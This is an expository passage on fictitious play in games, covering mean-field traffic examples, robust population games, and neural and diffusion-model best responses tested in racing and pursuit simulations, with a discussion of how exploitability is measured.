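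Facchinei and colleagues also describe a wireless network in which each pair of transmitter and receiver chooses a data rate. A faster rate needs more power, which interferes with the other pairs. The shared constraint limits the rates to those that some choice of powers can support. With two pairs, it reduces to

$$x_1+x_2\le\log\frac{G_{11}G_{22}}{G_{12}G_{21}},$$

where $G_{ij}$ measures how strongly receiver $i$ hears transmitter $j$. This is a cap on total output again. If both pairs always want a faster rate and they take turns without a penalty, the first mover takes the whole cap. The rewards in this model need not be concave, but each pair chooses a single number, so it only has to search an interval for the global optimum.

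### Games with very many small players

A *mean-field game* is a model with so many players that no single one affects the total. Each player responds to the distribution of all players. In equilibrium, if everyone plays the best response to that distribution, the same distribution results.

Suppose a large number of drivers choose between two roads, and a driver's reward is 1 minus the share of drivers on the same road. If 60 per cent start on road A and everyone replies to the latest traffic, they all move to road B, then all to road A, and keep switching forever. Taking turns, which helped the firms, is not possible within a crowd, because identical players who see the same traffic all reply at once. The usual remedy is for drivers to reply to the average of past traffic. The average share on road A then goes 0.6, 0.3, 0.53, 0.4, 0.52 and approaches one half. The crowd can also produce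 this distribution, with half of the drivers on each road.

In most mean-field games the players move through a series of states over time, and a decision is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Modellers often describe the rule by the share of players who are in each state and take each action at each time. These shares satisfy linear equations, because everyone who leaves one state must arrive in another, so the average of two feasible sets of shares is also feasible. Averaging the rules can give a different result. Suppose that in one round 90 per cent of players reach a state and all turn left there, and in the next round 10 per cent reach it and all turn right. With averaged shares, 90 per cent of the players in that state turn left, and with averaged rules, 50 per cent do.

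Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026), in *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, study several large populations that affect each other only through their rewards, such as trading algorithms and human investors who trade the same stock. Each population maximizes its worst-case reward over every path the others could follow under their own rules of movement while staying within a set distance of the expected path at each time. Jeloka and colleagues prove that exploitability tends to zero under fictitious play, even though the worst case makes the objective nonlinear. They illustrate the result with simulations that include stock trading on real data.

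The theorem needs some assumptions about the rewards, as the following example shows. Two populations each choose among three places. A member of the first population earns a reward equal to the share of the second population at the same place. A member of the second earns a reward equal to the share of the first population at the place that Shapley's game pairs with their own. This is Shapley's game with continuous decisions, so the averages cycle and exploitability does not tend to zero.

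Jeloka and colleagues also show that replies to the latest distribution form a contraction if an entropy term rewards players for spreading their choices. In the two-road game, such a term makes the share of drivers who choose A change smoothly with the traffic. If its weight is $\eta$, a small deviation from one half is multiplied by $-1/(2\eta)$ in each round. Replies to the latest distribution therefore converge without averaging if $\eta$ is above ½. The entropy term usually shifts the equilibrium, although in this symmetric example the equilibrium stays at one half.

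### Neural networks as best responses

A racing car or a pursuing robot needs a rule that turns its observations into steering and acceleration at every moment. No solver can find the best rule exactly, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it.

*Deep Fictitious Play for Games with Continuous Action Spaces* (Kamra, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies fictitious play to two-player games with continuous actions. Its method, DeepFP, is a form of distributional fictitious play. It stores every past action in a memory and samples from it to represent the opponent. One network learns to predict both players' rewards from their actions. Each player also has a network that turns random numbers into actions, and training adjusts it to raise that player's predicted reward. If the rewards jump and so provide no gradient for this training, a conventional solver can replace the player's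 network.

*DiffFP* uses a diffusion model as the best response. The model starts from random noise and removes it in several steps to produce an action. It can represent several separate good actions, such as passing a car on the left or on the right. A policy that draws from a bell curve tends to settle on one of them or to centre itself between them, where the other car is. In each round, both players train against opponents drawn from the pool of all earlier policies, so the method is distributional play with simultaneous updating.

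Leslie and Collins proved that fictitious play still converges to equilibrium with approximate replies if the replies' shortfall from the best payoff and the weight on the newest reply tend to zero, and the weights sum to infinity. Their theorem also allows random errors that average out. It covers two-player zero-sum games, potential games and almost all two-player games in which one player has two options. It applies only to games with finitely many options, but Danskin's result allows inaccurate replies in two-player zero-sum games with continuous decisions.

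*DiffFP* cites this theorem, and its weights of $1/(k+1)$ satisfy the conditions on the weights. The theorem also requires the shortfall to vanish, which a fixed amount of training in each round does not guarantee. The racing game is also not zero-sum, since both cars lose when they collide. The evidence for convergence in these games is therefore experimental.

The experiments compare *DiffFP* with three other learning methods, SAC, TD3 and QSM, inside the same fictitious-play loop. In races where the attacking car starts behind, *DiffFP* closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials and crashed once. QSM did so in 3 trials and crashed in 4. This fourfold advantage over QSM is well below the 30-fold average in the abstract.

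The other tests are pursuit games. In the decoy game, a team tries to reach a target without revealing it to an adversary. In the tag game, one player tries to escape three pursuers. The table gives the evading side's wins in 100 games.

| Other method | Decoy: *DiffFP* evades it | Decoy: it evades *DiffFP* | Tag: *DiffFP* evades it | Tag: it evades *DiffFP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 79 | 62 | 81 | 75 |
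| TD3 | 75 | 50 | 89 | 66 |
| QSM | 75 | 63 | 64 | 68 |

*DiffFP* came out ahead in every pairing except tag against QSM.

Measured exploitability was less reliable than these matches. By this measure, SAC and TD3 seemed to have converged in the racing game, but the TD3 cars often looped without making progress and the SAC cars often left the track. A looping car is easy to beat, so the true exploitability must have been high. When a weak learner supplies the best responses, it can miss the winning reply, which makes the measured value too low. Kamra and colleagues instead search for better replies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates found so far and does not share the trained networks' weaknesses.
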